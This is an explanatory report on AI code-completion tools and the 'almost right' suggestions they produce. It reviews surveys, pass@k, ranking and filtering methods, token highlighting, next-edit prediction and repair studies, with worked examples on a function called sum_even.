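Experience makes little difference to how much people say they trust AI output. In a Stack Overflow survey (2025), 6.1% of people learning to code highly trusted its accuracy, compared with 2.5% of developers with more than ten years' experience. The shares who highly distrusted it were almost the same, at 19.7% and 20.7%.

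Expertise also depends on the task. A senior Python developer who accepts a function in Rust, a language they have never used, is closer to a novice. Many developers use AI where they can best judge the result. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know.

### What surveys say about almost-right code

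People who claim that near misses are a common problem usually cite Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. Respondents could select all the problems or frustrations they had encountered with AI tools. Of 31,476 respondents, 66% chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% chose "Debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming". Some outlets have mistakenly reported 45% as the figure for the first answer.

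No other answer was nearly as common. Only 16.3% said it was hard to understand how or why the code worked, and 4% had encountered no problems. The 66% who chose "almost right" are a share of everyone who answered, including the 23.5% who said they didn't use AI tools regularly. Among the rest, the share who chose "almost right" must be between 56% and 86%, depending on how many of that 23.5% also chose it.

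The survey is good evidence that respondents commonly run into almost-right output and dislike it, but it doesn't measure how much time they lose. A developer who sees one near miss a month and a developer who sees twenty a day tick the same box. "Almost right" may cover more than near misses as defined here, such as a large patch with the right structure and a dozen faults. The debugging answer is about time, but it doesn't specify the comparison or the size of the difference. Debugging can take longer even when the whole task takes less time, because the developer didn't have to write the code.

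A list of frustrations also leaves out the time a near miss saves. Near miss A is frustrating but still saves 65 seconds, while a programmer who never notices the fault in B won't be frustrated by it. In the same survey, 69% of respondents who rated the effects of AI agents agreed that agents had increased their productivity, though only 38% agreed that they had improved the quality of their code.

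Stack Overflow's summaries of its 2026 results focus on use and trust instead of frustrations. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 48% of respondents trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Another 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks, and 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. The most common answer matches the calculation, because faults are hard to miss in output that is easy to verify.

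Stack Overflow also says that the share of respondents with some trust in AI rose from 31% to more than 87% in a year, but it asked a different question each year. In 2025 people rated their trust on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026 they chose the conditions under which they trust AI, and the 87% includes those who trust it only for low-risk tasks. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes other limits on comparison. People choose whether to take the survey, Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own channels, and in 2026 it stopped asking whether they were developers by profession.

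Other surveys that cover time directly have conflicting results. The software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, as reported in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). In a survey by METR (May 2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. Their median estimate for speed was a threefold increase.

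The two surveys asked different people different questions, so both trends could be real. But METR's first trial showed that developers can believe they are 20% faster while working 19% slower. METR also gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of the new estimates. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they had that trial in mind.

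## Choosing how many alternatives to show, and in what order

A completion tool can offer several candidates. Copilot users, for example, can open a panel in Visual Studio Code that shows up to ten, as Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. Showing more candidates makes it more likely that one is correct, but the programmer still has to read them and recognise the correct one.

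### The pass@k formula

Evaluators measure the benefit of extra candidates with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated solutions passes all the unit tests. For each task, Chen and colleagues generate n candidates, count the c that pass, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k candidates out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong, where c is the number of correct candidates. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of picking only wrong candidates. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

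Suppose a model generates 10 candidates for `sum_even` and 3 are correct. Then pass@1 is 0.30. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five candidates, C(7, 5) = 21 include no correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. Each extra candidate adds less than the one before. The second raises the chance of including a correct candidate by 23 percentage points, and the fifth raises it by 8.

Chen and colleagues warn that the shortcut of calculating 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵, which gives 0.83, is biased and comes out too low on average.

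The formula also assumes that the tool picks its k candidates at random. If a tool ranks them, each task scores 1 if any of the top k is correct and 0 otherwise, as *Top Pass* (2024) explains. *Top Pass* trains a small model to read the task and the code and put correct candidates near the top.

Raising pass@k can make the first suggestion worse. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, because a higher temperature makes the candidates more varied. A tool that uses the same high temperature for its panel and its inline suggestion will show more varied alternatives in the panel but a worse suggestion at the cursor.

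According to *HPC-Coder-V2* (2024), which studies models that write code for parallel computers, many papers now report only pass@1 because models have become better at getting code right and users want it right the first time.

### Why 0.92 is too optimistic for a person

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k candidates, but programmers have no such oracle.

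Suppose five of the seven wrong candidates for `sum_even` are like near miss B and two are like near miss A. The programmer reads the candidates in random order and accepts the first one that looks right. As in the earlier time calculation, they always notice the fault in A but miss the fault in B 40% of the time. They never reject a correct candidate.

| | One candidate | Five candidates |
|---|---|---|
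| A correct candidate is on the screen | 30% | 92% |
| The programmer accepts a correct one | 30% | 62% |
| The programmer accepts one like B | 20% | 37% |
| The programmer accepts none | 50% | 1% |

The programmer's chance of ending up with correct code doubles but stays far below 92%, and the chance of accepting a hidden fault nearly doubles. If each accepted B later wastes 30 minutes, the average time lost rises from 6 minutes to 11. Writing the function by hand takes only 90 seconds, so with these invented numbers five unranked candidates are worse than one.

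Extra candidates also add little when they share a fault. If a model gets three tasks in ten right every time and the other seven wrong every time, its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 0.30. A programmer who opens the panel on one of those seven tasks only reads the same mistake again.

### How correctness changes with rank

Moradi Dakhel and colleagues also broke down their 50 Copilot solutions per assignment by rank. These are the shares that were correct across the five sets of ten:

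| Task | First suggestions | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential search | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Unique birthdays | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Removing duplicates | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Sorting people, oldest first | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Largest k elements | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| All five tasks | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

These shares imply that 52% of first suggestions were correct, compared with 41% of those ranked second to fifth and 30% of those ranked sixth to tenth. Copilot's order was therefore informative on average.

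A programmer gains from the panel only if the first suggestion is wrong and a later one is right. That never happened on three of the five tasks, because the first suggestion was always correct on two of them and all 50 suggestions failed on the third, the birthday task. On the sorting task, the panel contained correct answers, but never among the first three.

The panel also offered fewer distinct solutions than its length suggests. On the task of removing duplicates, Copilot produced 28 correct solutions in five attempts, but only 2 were distinct when the researchers ignored variable names and comments. Of the 22 correct solutions in a sample of student submissions, 21 were distinct. Copilot filters out repeated suggestions by comparing characters, so it treated two otherwise identical loops as different if one used `i` and the other `item`.

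Siroš, Singelée and Preneel (2024), in *GitHub Copilot*, provide much more data by rank. They collected every suggestion Copilot made for up to 1,760 problems from the practice site LeetCode in each of four languages, and submitted more than 50,000 solutions to the site's own tests. These figures come from their counts and leave out problems for which Copilot suggested nothing:

| Language | First suggestion correct | At least one correct |
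|---|---|---|
| Java | 60% | 77% |
| C++ | 58% | 75% |
| Python | 55% | 69% |
| Rust | 45% | 67% |

Copilot made about nine suggestions per problem in Java, and 77% of the problems got at least one correct suggestion. If each suggestion had an independent 60% chance of being correct, practically every problem would have gotten one. The actual share was lower because Copilot's suggestions for the same problem tended to be correct or incorrect together.

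Rank predicted correctness less well here. On easy Java problems, 79.5% of first suggestions and 79.3% of fourth suggestions were correct, and the share fell to 57.2% only by the tenth. On medium Rust problems, second suggestions were correct more often than first suggestions (44.9% against 39.6%), on almost the same problems. Comparisons with lower ranks are less reliable, because a tenth suggestion exists only for problems where Copilot made at least ten suggestions.

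A similar study, *Assessing and Analyzing the Correctness of GitHub Copilot's Code Suggestions* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers 2,033 LeetCode problems. Copilot gave at least one correct suggestion for 70.0% of them, but that figure counts a correct suggestion in C, Java, JavaScript or Python. For a programmer who needs the answer in a particular language, the rate was lower, from 29.7% for C to 57.7% for Java.

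In *From Copilot to Pilot*, Pudari and Ernst (2023) tested Copilot's style instead of its correctness, using 25 small Python tasks that each have a customary solution, or idiom. Copilot's first suggestion used the idiom in 2 tasks, and one of the other nine did in 8 more. In those 8 tasks the idiom typically came fifth or sixth, and only once second. Showing three suggestions instead of one would have added a single idiom. In a similar test of 25 recommended JavaScript practices, the first suggestion followed the practice in 3 cases and a later suggestion did in 5. Pudari and Ernst counted only first suggestions as passes, since scrolling through the rest defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

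Most of these results come from early versions of Copilot. A strong 2026 model gets most short functions right on the first attempt, so the other nine suggestions add less.

### Ranking by probability or by agreement

The ranking method that takes the least computation uses the probabilities that the model computed while generating the candidates. The software averages the logarithms of the token probabilities in each candidate and puts the highest average first. Ranking by the total instead favours short code, since every extra token lowers the total. Chen and colleagues found that ranking by the total can be slightly worse than choosing at random.

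They tested the average on Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on standalone functions. A random candidate solved 37.7% of HumanEval tasks. Choosing the candidate with the highest average out of 100 solved 44.5%, and using the tests to choose would have solved 77.5%. Ranking by probability closed about a sixth of the gap between choosing at random and choosing with the tests.

This method can correct an error the model makes occasionally, but not one it usually makes. If the model usually prints when asked to print, the unlikely `return` lowers near miss A's average, and a correct candidate ranks above it. But if the model usually ends such functions with `return`, A ranks first. The same applies to near miss B and its missing condition.

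Another method is to run all the candidates on the same inputs, group those that give the same outputs, and pick one from the largest group. This relies on correct candidates agreeing with each other more often than wrong ones do, so it doesn't require knowing the correct outputs.

That fails for the ten `sum_even` candidates. If an input contains a negative even number, the five candidates like B form the largest group and beat the three correct ones. If no input does, B and the correct function give identical outputs, so they form one group of eight, and a random pick from it is more likely to be B. Near miss A loses either way only because it is outnumbered, and it would win if there were six candidates like it.

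### Ranking with generated tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, combine agreement with tests that the model writes itself. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who introduced Codex.) Their method has four steps:

1. The model generates many candidates, 100 per task on HumanEval.
2. The same model gets the function header with an empty body, a comment asking it to check the function's correctness, and the word `assert`. It continues with tests, each consisting of an input and an expected output.
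3. The software runs every candidate on every test and groups the candidates that pass exactly the same tests.
4. It multiplies the number of candidates in each group by the number of tests they pass, and picks a candidate from the group with the highest score.

A test with a wrong expected output does limited damage, because few candidates should agree with it. With the strongest Codex model in the study, CodeT raised pass@1 from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval, where grouping by output alone reached 55.1%, and from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP. The weaker model InCoder gained only 4.2 points on HumanEval, and the researchers attribute the strongest model's larger gain to better tests.

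Pass@2 is the most useful result for deciding how many candidates to show. CodeT's top two candidates included a correct one 75.1% of the time, about as often as ten random candidates did (74.9%). Good ranking can therefore shorten the list from ten candidates to two without lowering the chance that it includes a correct one.

Whether CodeT would put a correct `sum_even` first depends on its tests. Suppose the model writes six tests with correct expected outputs:

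| Group | Candidates | Score if one test has a negative even number | Score if three tests do | Score if the tests check the returned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Like near miss B | 5 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Like near miss A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The first two scores depend on the tests capturing what the function prints. If the tests include only one negative even number, B wins because more candidates share its fault, but if they include three, the correct group wins.

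In the last column, the tests compare the returned value, as CodeT's tests do. Only near miss A passes them, so CodeT would put it first. That ranking is wrong because the tests contain the same misunderstanding as the code. The same could happen with B if the model writes expected outputs that ignore the word "positive".

CodeT's scoring assumes that wrong candidates vary and rarely agree by chance. Copilot's answers to the sorting task did not fit that assumption, since most had the same wrong order.

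### Asking the programmer to confirm a test

TiCoder, a method from Fakhoury and colleagues, asks the programmer to settle what the request meant. It generates candidates and tests, runs them against each other, and looks for the test that divides the candidates most evenly, because either answer will then eliminate many of them. The programmer says whether that test should pass. TiCoder removes the candidates that contradict the answer, and can then ask about another test. At the end, it ranks the remaining candidates by how many of the generated tests they pass.

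For `sum_even`, suppose one test expects the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]` to print 6 and another expects `[-4, 2, 5]` to print 2. Eight of the ten candidates pass the first test and three pass the second. The second test splits the candidates more evenly, so TiCoder asks about it first. When the programmer confirms it, only the three correct candidates remain. This one question removes both A and B and draws attention to negative numbers, which the programmer may not have considered.

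The wording of the question is again a risk for near miss A. If TiCoder shows `sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 6`, a programmer who checks only the arithmetic will confirm it, and TiCoder will remove every function that prints. The question needs to include the expected screen output.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method on 15 people, some from industry and some from academia. Each participant did three short Python tasks under three conditions. Every task had one correct candidate and four wrong ones from GPT-3.5. Participants could run the code but not edit it, and had to say which candidate, if any, was correct. In one condition they saw all five candidates. In the other two they first answered questions about two tests, either by confirming or rejecting an output or by supplying it themselves, and then saw the remaining candidates.

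| | All five candidates | Confirm or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental load were statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not.

The first column is some of the best evidence on how much time and effort it takes to read alternatives. Participants spent about five and a half minutes on five short functions and were still wrong more often than right. Some wrote their own tests, but none of those tests exposed the bug.

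The experiment was small, and its design favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose tasks for which the model could write reasonable tests, and made sure that the tests would eliminate at least one wrong candidate. The method also depends on users answering correctly. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the claim that `[1, 2, 4, 6]` should give 0 correctly agreed. When people had to supply the output themselves, half answered 3, an error that eliminates every correct candidate.

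Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger simulation in which the answers came from the reference solution, so they were never wrong. Most of GPT-4's gain on MBPP came from the first question. One confirmed or rejected test raised pass@1 from 67.1% to 81.6%, and four more questions raised it only to 83.7%. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 46 points within five questions, but the results table gives an average of only about 33, even for the variant in which the simulated user supplies the correct outputs.

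### Newer ways of selecting among attempts

Recent research has mostly tried to select a candidate before the programmer sees any. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) groups candidates by symbolic equivalence, comparing their behaviour with the input treated as an unknown value instead of trying particular inputs. In principle, this can separate near miss B from the correct function even if no test contains a negative number. But it doesn't identify which group the programmer wanted, and a tool that favours the largest group would still choose B, by five candidates to three.

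To compare its method with CodeT, the same paper asks the model for tests 100 times per problem on an extended version of HumanEval and keeps up to 500. On the longer problems of LiveCodeBench, this took so much computation that the researchers cut it to 20 requests and at most 100 tests. A completion tool that has to answer within a fraction of a second can't do this after every pause in typing, but a tool that works on a task for several minutes can.

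*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the agreement between candidates and tests to discard bad tests instead of bad code. This could make CodeT's scores more reliable, but it would still keep a wrong test when many candidates make the same mistake. If five candidates print -2 for `[-4, 2, 5]` and three print 2, a test that wrongly expects -2 has more support than one that expects 2.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) spends computing time on repairing a single solution instead of selecting among several. The model writes tests, then the code, runs them, and revises the code or the tests when a test fails. The programmer has only one result to read.

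### What programmers do when they see two suggestions

Published figures on Copilot use don't show how often people open the panel of alternative suggestions. The logs from the 2022 preview, for example, include counts of suggestions shown and accepted, but don't separate suggestions in the panel from those at the cursor.

Chi and colleagues' Copilot Arena provides better evidence. It shows completions from two models, one above the other. The user presses Tab to accept the top one, presses Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing to ignore both. The software orders the completions randomly, so neither position has better code on average.

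Users who accepted a completion chose the top one 86% of the time. If position had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. If some users always took the top completion and the rest chose purely on content, the first group would have to account for 72% of the choices.

Users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion, so Chi and colleagues doubt that they were pressing Tab automatically. But 6 seconds may be just long enough to read the top completion, find it acceptable and stop. Users who chose the bottom completion took 9 seconds, and longer when the two were very similar. They were probably comparing details, which is how someone would spot a missing condition. Similarity made no such difference when users chose the top completion.

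Order therefore matters a lot, even with only two suggestions. If a tool puts near miss B above the correct function, most users who accept anything may well accept B. Chi and colleagues didn't check whether the completions were correct, so their study doesn't show how often this happened.

A second completion also takes time to generate. Copilot Arena waits until both are ready, so the slower model determines the delay. Users were less likely to accept either completion when the delay was longer. The team cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by choosing faster pairs of models.

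The tool served more than 4.5 million completions, and users accepted a completion from roughly one in every 200 pairs. That is far below the usual acceptance rates of around 30%, but the two figures aren't comparable if many of the completions disappeared before anyone could read them.

### Reading a second candidate or fixing the first

Once a programmer has noticed the fault in near miss A from the earlier example, fixing it is faster than looking for a replacement. Finding and fixing the fault takes 10 seconds and reading a suggestion takes 15, so reading a second one would take 5 seconds longer even if it were certain to be correct.

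The programmer may have to read several alternatives to find a correct one. If 3 of the remaining 9 candidates are correct and the order is random, the first correct one is on average in position 2.5, which means about 38 seconds of reading. With these numbers, looking at alternatives makes sense only if the repair would take longer than that. Many of the failures that Wang and colleagues examined on HumanEval would take longer to repair, since whole blocks of code were missing or wrong.

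Near miss B is different because the programmer may not know that it needs fixing, so a second candidate can help even if the programmer never uses it. Five of the nine other candidates (the three correct ones and the two like A) contain `n > 0`, and a programmer who compares B with one of them may notice the difference and wonder about negative numbers. If that lowers the chance of missing the fault from 40% to 30%, 15 seconds of reading saves 180 seconds on average. But the other four candidates have the same fault as B, and seeing the same code twice may make the programmer more confident in it.

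A tool could make such comparisons easier by highlighting the line where two candidates differ, or by asking about an input for which they give different outputs, as TiCoder does. Answering a question about one list is probably quicker than reading a second function, and the programmer doesn't have to spot the difference.

There is no direct evidence on the choice between repairing a candidate and reading on to the next. Fakhoury and colleagues didn't let participants edit the candidates, and Chi and colleagues left it to future work to measure how much of an accepted completion survives. The nearest comparison is the experiment with students in Auckland, who usually edited code with a planted bug before asking for new code. But the software put a new bug into nearly every correct replacement, so asking for new code rarely gave those students a correct alternative.

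## Filtering, marking and repairing suggestions

A completion tool with one doubtful suggestion can hide it, mark the part most likely to be wrong, or help the programmer repair it. All three are harder for near miss B, because nothing on the screen or in a typical log shows that a condition is missing.

### Hiding suggestions that programmers would reject

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived a rule for when a suggestion is worth showing. If the tool shows it, the programmer reads it, then either accepts and edits it or rejects it and writes the code by hand. If the tool hides it, the programmer just writes the code. Showing the suggestion saves time on average if the chance of acceptance is above this threshold:

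threshold = (reading time + waiting time) ÷ (time to write by hand − time to edit after accepting)

The threshold for near miss A is 15 ÷ (90 − 10), or 19%, using the invented times from earlier and assuming no waiting time. The tool should therefore show A even if programmers reject it four times out of five.

The rule assumes that accepting and editing a suggestion takes less time than writing the code. That isn't true of near miss B once the time it takes up later is included, so a tool shouldn't show B, however likely the programmer is to accept it. But if the programmer accepts B without noticing the mistake, the log records it like any other accepted suggestion, and a filter that learns from the log will favour similar code.

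The researchers couldn't apply the full rule because their best model of reading time explained only 13% of its variation. Instead, they trained models to predict acceptance and hid suggestions that scored too low. Before the tool generates a suggestion, a first model predicts acceptance from the programmer's code and recent actions. If that prediction is confident enough, it determines whether to show a suggestion, which saves computation. Otherwise, the tool generates the suggestion, and a second model's prediction determines whether to show it.

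They tested this on two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft. These are the results for two settings, converted to counts per 1,000 suggestions:

| | No filter | Cautious filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0 | 253 | 529 |
| Hidden, but would have been accepted | 0 | 13 | 46 |
| Acceptance rate of the rest | 22.5% | 28% | 38% |

The paper gives 45.6% for the last figure but calls it a likely overestimate. Its formula subtracts too few of the hidden acceptances, and the reported error rate implies 38%. The strong filter reduces clutter on the screen, but it hides about one in five of the suggestions that programmers would have accepted.

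The test replayed old logs, so it can't show whether anyone would have worked faster. GitHub has since put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot, and Mozannar and colleagues report that similar filters raised its acceptance rate. They also note that a rejected suggestion may have been useful. A programmer who reads near miss A, likes the loop and types a corrected version by hand has benefited from the suggestion, but the log records a rejection. A filter trained on that log learns to hide such suggestions. The researchers recommend a keyboard shortcut for bringing hidden suggestions back.

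What the programmer is doing also affects acceptance. For the 21 programmers who had labelled their own Copilot sessions, a model predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time from the logs alone and 84% of the time with the labels as well. A filter in an ordinary editor doesn't have those labels. Jiang and colleagues report that a suggestion's similarity to the code the developer eventually writes is also a good predictor, but no filter can use it.

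*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a deployed filter that uses only the developer's behaviour in the editor and never examines the suggestion. It can avoid interrupting someone who is busy, but it can't distinguish A or B from the correct function. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* infers from JetBrains's 30% acceptance rate that a filter could remove about two thirds of completions without much harm to users. That would require a nearly perfect filter, and the estimate assumes that every rejected suggestion is worthless.

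### Why acceptance favours short suggestions

A tool could also use predicted acceptance to choose how much code to show. Ziegler and colleagues' warning about splitting suggestions applies here, because a tool that maximises acceptance may cut suggestions short.

Mozannar and colleagues cut off the correct solutions to the 164 HumanEval tasks after every token and scored each piece with a model that predicts whether programmers will accept a suggestion. Ideally, the complete solution would score highest. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the best-scoring piece ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 tasks, and for at least 40 tasks it was a single token. This bias toward short pieces did not appear when the prompt contained only the task description. Part of the bias could come from the training data, because the model was trained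 on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short already.

For `sum_even`, such a tool might suggest only `total = 0`. That line is correct and comes before the faults in both A and B, but accepting it saves the programmer about two seconds.

### Highlighting doubtful tokens

A tool can highlight the tokens that need checking instead of hiding the whole suggestion. The easiest method is to highlight tokens the model gave a low probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with highlighting the tokens that people were most likely to edit.

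The researchers chose three easy LeetCode problems and used Codex to generate one faulty solution to each. Nine programmers then corrected the solutions, with six working on each problem. In one method, the researchers highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed or deleted. For the other method, they set the probability cutoff so that it highlighted almost the same number of characters in total (205, compared with 203).

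Thirty other programmers, all employees of a large technology company, then repaired the three solutions. Each person had one solution with no highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted and one with frequently edited tokens highlighted, in random order. They had unit tests and up to 10 minutes per problem.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Frequently edited tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
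| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

People worked significantly faster when frequently edited tokens were highlighted than when improbable ones were. The difference in speed between highlighting frequently edited tokens and highlighting nothing fell just short of statistical significance, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the effect on speed, since 44% of participants ran out of time with frequently edited tokens highlighted, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions.

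The probability highlights failed because improbable code isn't necessarily wrong. One participant complained that the highlights were "on stuff that it had gotten right". A new variable, for example, could have many good names, so each name is improbable. A wrong token can also be very probable, as `return` often is at the end of a function.

The other highlights did change what people edited. People kept 35.3% of the highlighted tokens, compared with 53.5% of the same tokens without highlighting. But this version of the method can't work in a real editor, because six people have to repair each suggestion before the programmer sees it. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose training a model on logs of past edits instead. Its predictions would be less accurate, so the study shows roughly what good highlights could achieve.

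Even good highlights can draw attention away from a second fault. One solution for converting numbers to base 7 added an extra `0` to every result. The highlights marked that `0`, and deleting it made all the tests pass, but the function still failed on one edge case. Three of the nine people with these highlights left the edge case broken, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none. The three with the good highlights submitted soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average. These numbers are too small to show that highlights make programmers careless, but overlooking a second fault is the kind of mistake that makes near miss B harmful.

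If six people had repaired near miss A, they would all have changed `return`, and the tool would highlight it. B's repair only inserts text. The researchers counted a token as edited when someone changed it, deleted it or commented it out, so their method would highlight nothing in B.

### Marking where samples disagree

Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, found doubtful regions without using records of human edits. Their software generates 31 completions and displays the most probable one. It treats all 31 as guesses at what the programmer wants, then looks for the marks that would be most useful on average across those guesses.

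In a simple version of the scoring, an unmarked token earns 1 point if the programmer keeps it and loses 1 if the programmer deletes it. A marked token earns less when kept, because the programmer spent time checking it, and loses less when deleted, because the programmer had a warning. One example in the paper uses 0.7 and 0.3 points. If a share p of the samples keep the token, the average scores are:

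- unmarked: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- marked: 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3

With these weights, marking scores higher when p is below 0.7, so the software marks a token if fewer than 70% of the samples agree with it. The full method also follows the structure of the code so that it marks whole expressions, and it can mark a gap where code may be missing.

Of the ten `sum_even` candidates from the previous section, three are correct, five are like B and two are like A. If the tool displays A, it marks `return`, because only two of the ten candidates agree with that word. If it displays B, `print` stays unmarked because eight candidates agree with it. But the three correct candidates and the two like A also contain `n > 0`, which B lacks, so the full method could mark the gap after `n % 2 == 0`. No other kind of marking described here could expose B's fault without a test. This method stops working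 if all ten candidates have the same fault, because they then agree.

The researchers tested the method on 45,000 completions of existing code in four languages and scored how well the marks matched the places where a completion differed from the original code. The F1 score, which combines the share of marks that were right and the share of differences that were marked, was 72, compared with 64 for the best method based on token probabilities. No programmers took part, so the gain in accuracy may not make repairs faster.

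The software was also too slow for a completion tool, taking between one second and one minute per suggestion. Johnson and colleagues mention a smaller model trained to imitate its results in real time, with comparable accuracy.

### Predicting the next edit

Once the programmer starts repairing a suggestion, the tool has better evidence of what they want. Next-edit suggestion uses recent changes to predict where the programmer will edit next and what they will write. *NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Chinese technology company Ant Group. It works without typed instructions. One model predicts the location, and the programmer presses Tab to jump there. A second model proposes the change, and the programmer presses Tab again to accept it.

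The team trained both models on sequences of real edits. Consecutive edits are often unrelated, so the team used a language model to find examples where the next edit didn't follow from the earlier ones, and changed the correct answer for those to "no change". General models are more likely to make unneeded edits. On test cases where the code should have stayed the same, Claude 4 left it unchanged only 15% of the time, compared with 86% for the much smaller NES model.

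When an edit was needed, NES reproduced the developer's change exactly 27.7% of the time. It responds in under 250 milliseconds and serves more than 20,000 developers. The paper reports "effective" acceptance rates of 51.55% for locations and 43.44% for edits, but these are the raw rates multiplied by 1.84, the average number of lines per accepted suggestion. The raw rates are therefore about 28% and 24%, and these are the figures to compare with other tools.

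Suppose a file contains five functions like near miss A. After the programmer changes `return total` to `print(total)` in the first, a next-edit tool can suggest the same change in the other four. In near miss B, the tool could complete the condition once the programmer has typed `and`. But a programmer who hasn't noticed B's fault won't start that edit, so the tool will have nothing to complete.

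A wrong first edit could spread in the same way. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), a study of security faults in next-edit suggestions, found that 75.5% of its survey respondents often or always used editors with built-in AI, and warns that such wide use would spread insecure suggestions.

### Smart Paste at Google

Google's Smart Paste is a narrower tool that repairs code just after a developer pastes it. Pasted code is often a near miss because the new file may use a different variable name or path format. In Google's logs, developers followed 72% of pastes with edits in the same place. For *Smart Paste*, Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Google's Gemini model on more than 7 million such events. Early versions, trained only on pastes that developers had edited, suggested changes too often. The acceptance rate rose after the team added pastes that had needed no edits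 to the training data.

Developers accepted 45% of the suggestions, each of which changed about 22 characters. After 30 minutes, 58% of the added characters were still in the file, compared with 54% for ordinary completion. Accepted characters made up more than 1% of all code written at Google. The median delay was 346 milliseconds.

The predictions were often near misses. On held-out pastes that needed an edit, the model exactly matched the developer's version in only 33.5% of cases. Its wrong answers still shared most of their text with the right ones, though much of that text may not have needed changing. Acceptance rose over time even though the model did not change, because developers learned to accept an imperfect fix and adjust it when that was faster than fixing the paste themselves.

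Acceptance also depended on how long suggestions stayed visible. The first version removed a suggestion as soon as the developer scrolled or moved the cursor. Keeping it on screen for at least two seconds raised the acceptance rate by 30.4%. The team also tried applying fixes automatically, but people in a user study preferred to decide for themselves, because even occasional wrong changes disrupted their work.

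If a developer pastes near miss A into a file where every similar function prints its result, Smart Paste might change the last line. It would have no basis for adding `n > 0` to B unless the surrounding code showed that only positive numbers count.

### Inferring the whole repair from one edit

A more ambitious approach would be for a tool to finish the repair after the programmer's first edit. Liang and colleagues used DECODE, their record of how developers edited accepted completions, to test whether models can do this. They gave each model a completion and the developer's first edit, and had it predict the final code.

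The real files had no tests, so the researchers could measure only how similar the predictions were to what developers wrote. To judge correctness, they wrote 15 short Python problems and scored each answer from 0, for undoing the developer's edit, to 3, for fully completing it. With scores rescaled to a maximum of 1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.71 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.69. They also trained six small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on DECODE. Training made the models' predictions more similar to developers' code, but the best one, Qwen3-8B, scored only 0.53 for correctness.

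The large models showed more understanding, but they also changed an average of 3.5 lines that should have stayed the same, compared with 1.5 for the trained small models. Undoing the developer's edit accounted for 71% of the large models' errors. In one problem, the developer had begun to add a comment, and DeepSeek deleted it and rewrote the loop. The small models more often relied too heavily on the edit, and in 26% of their errors they changed nothing further.

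With only 15 problems, the scores are a rough guide. The real data also contain final versions that nobody could predict, because a developer's plans may change after the first edit. But the type of error matters for near misses. Changing `return` to `print` in A completes the repair, so a tool that then restores `return` is worse than no tool because it undoes the programmer's fix.

### Self-repair from failed tests

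If the project has tests, the tool can repair a suggestion before the programmer sees it. In this process, called self-repair, the model writes a program and the tool runs the tests. If one fails, the model writes an explanation of the failure based on the error message, then a new version of the program.

Each repair takes computing time that the tool could have used for a fresh attempt. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared self-repair with generating the same number of programs independently. The study tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on problems from HumanEval and APPS.

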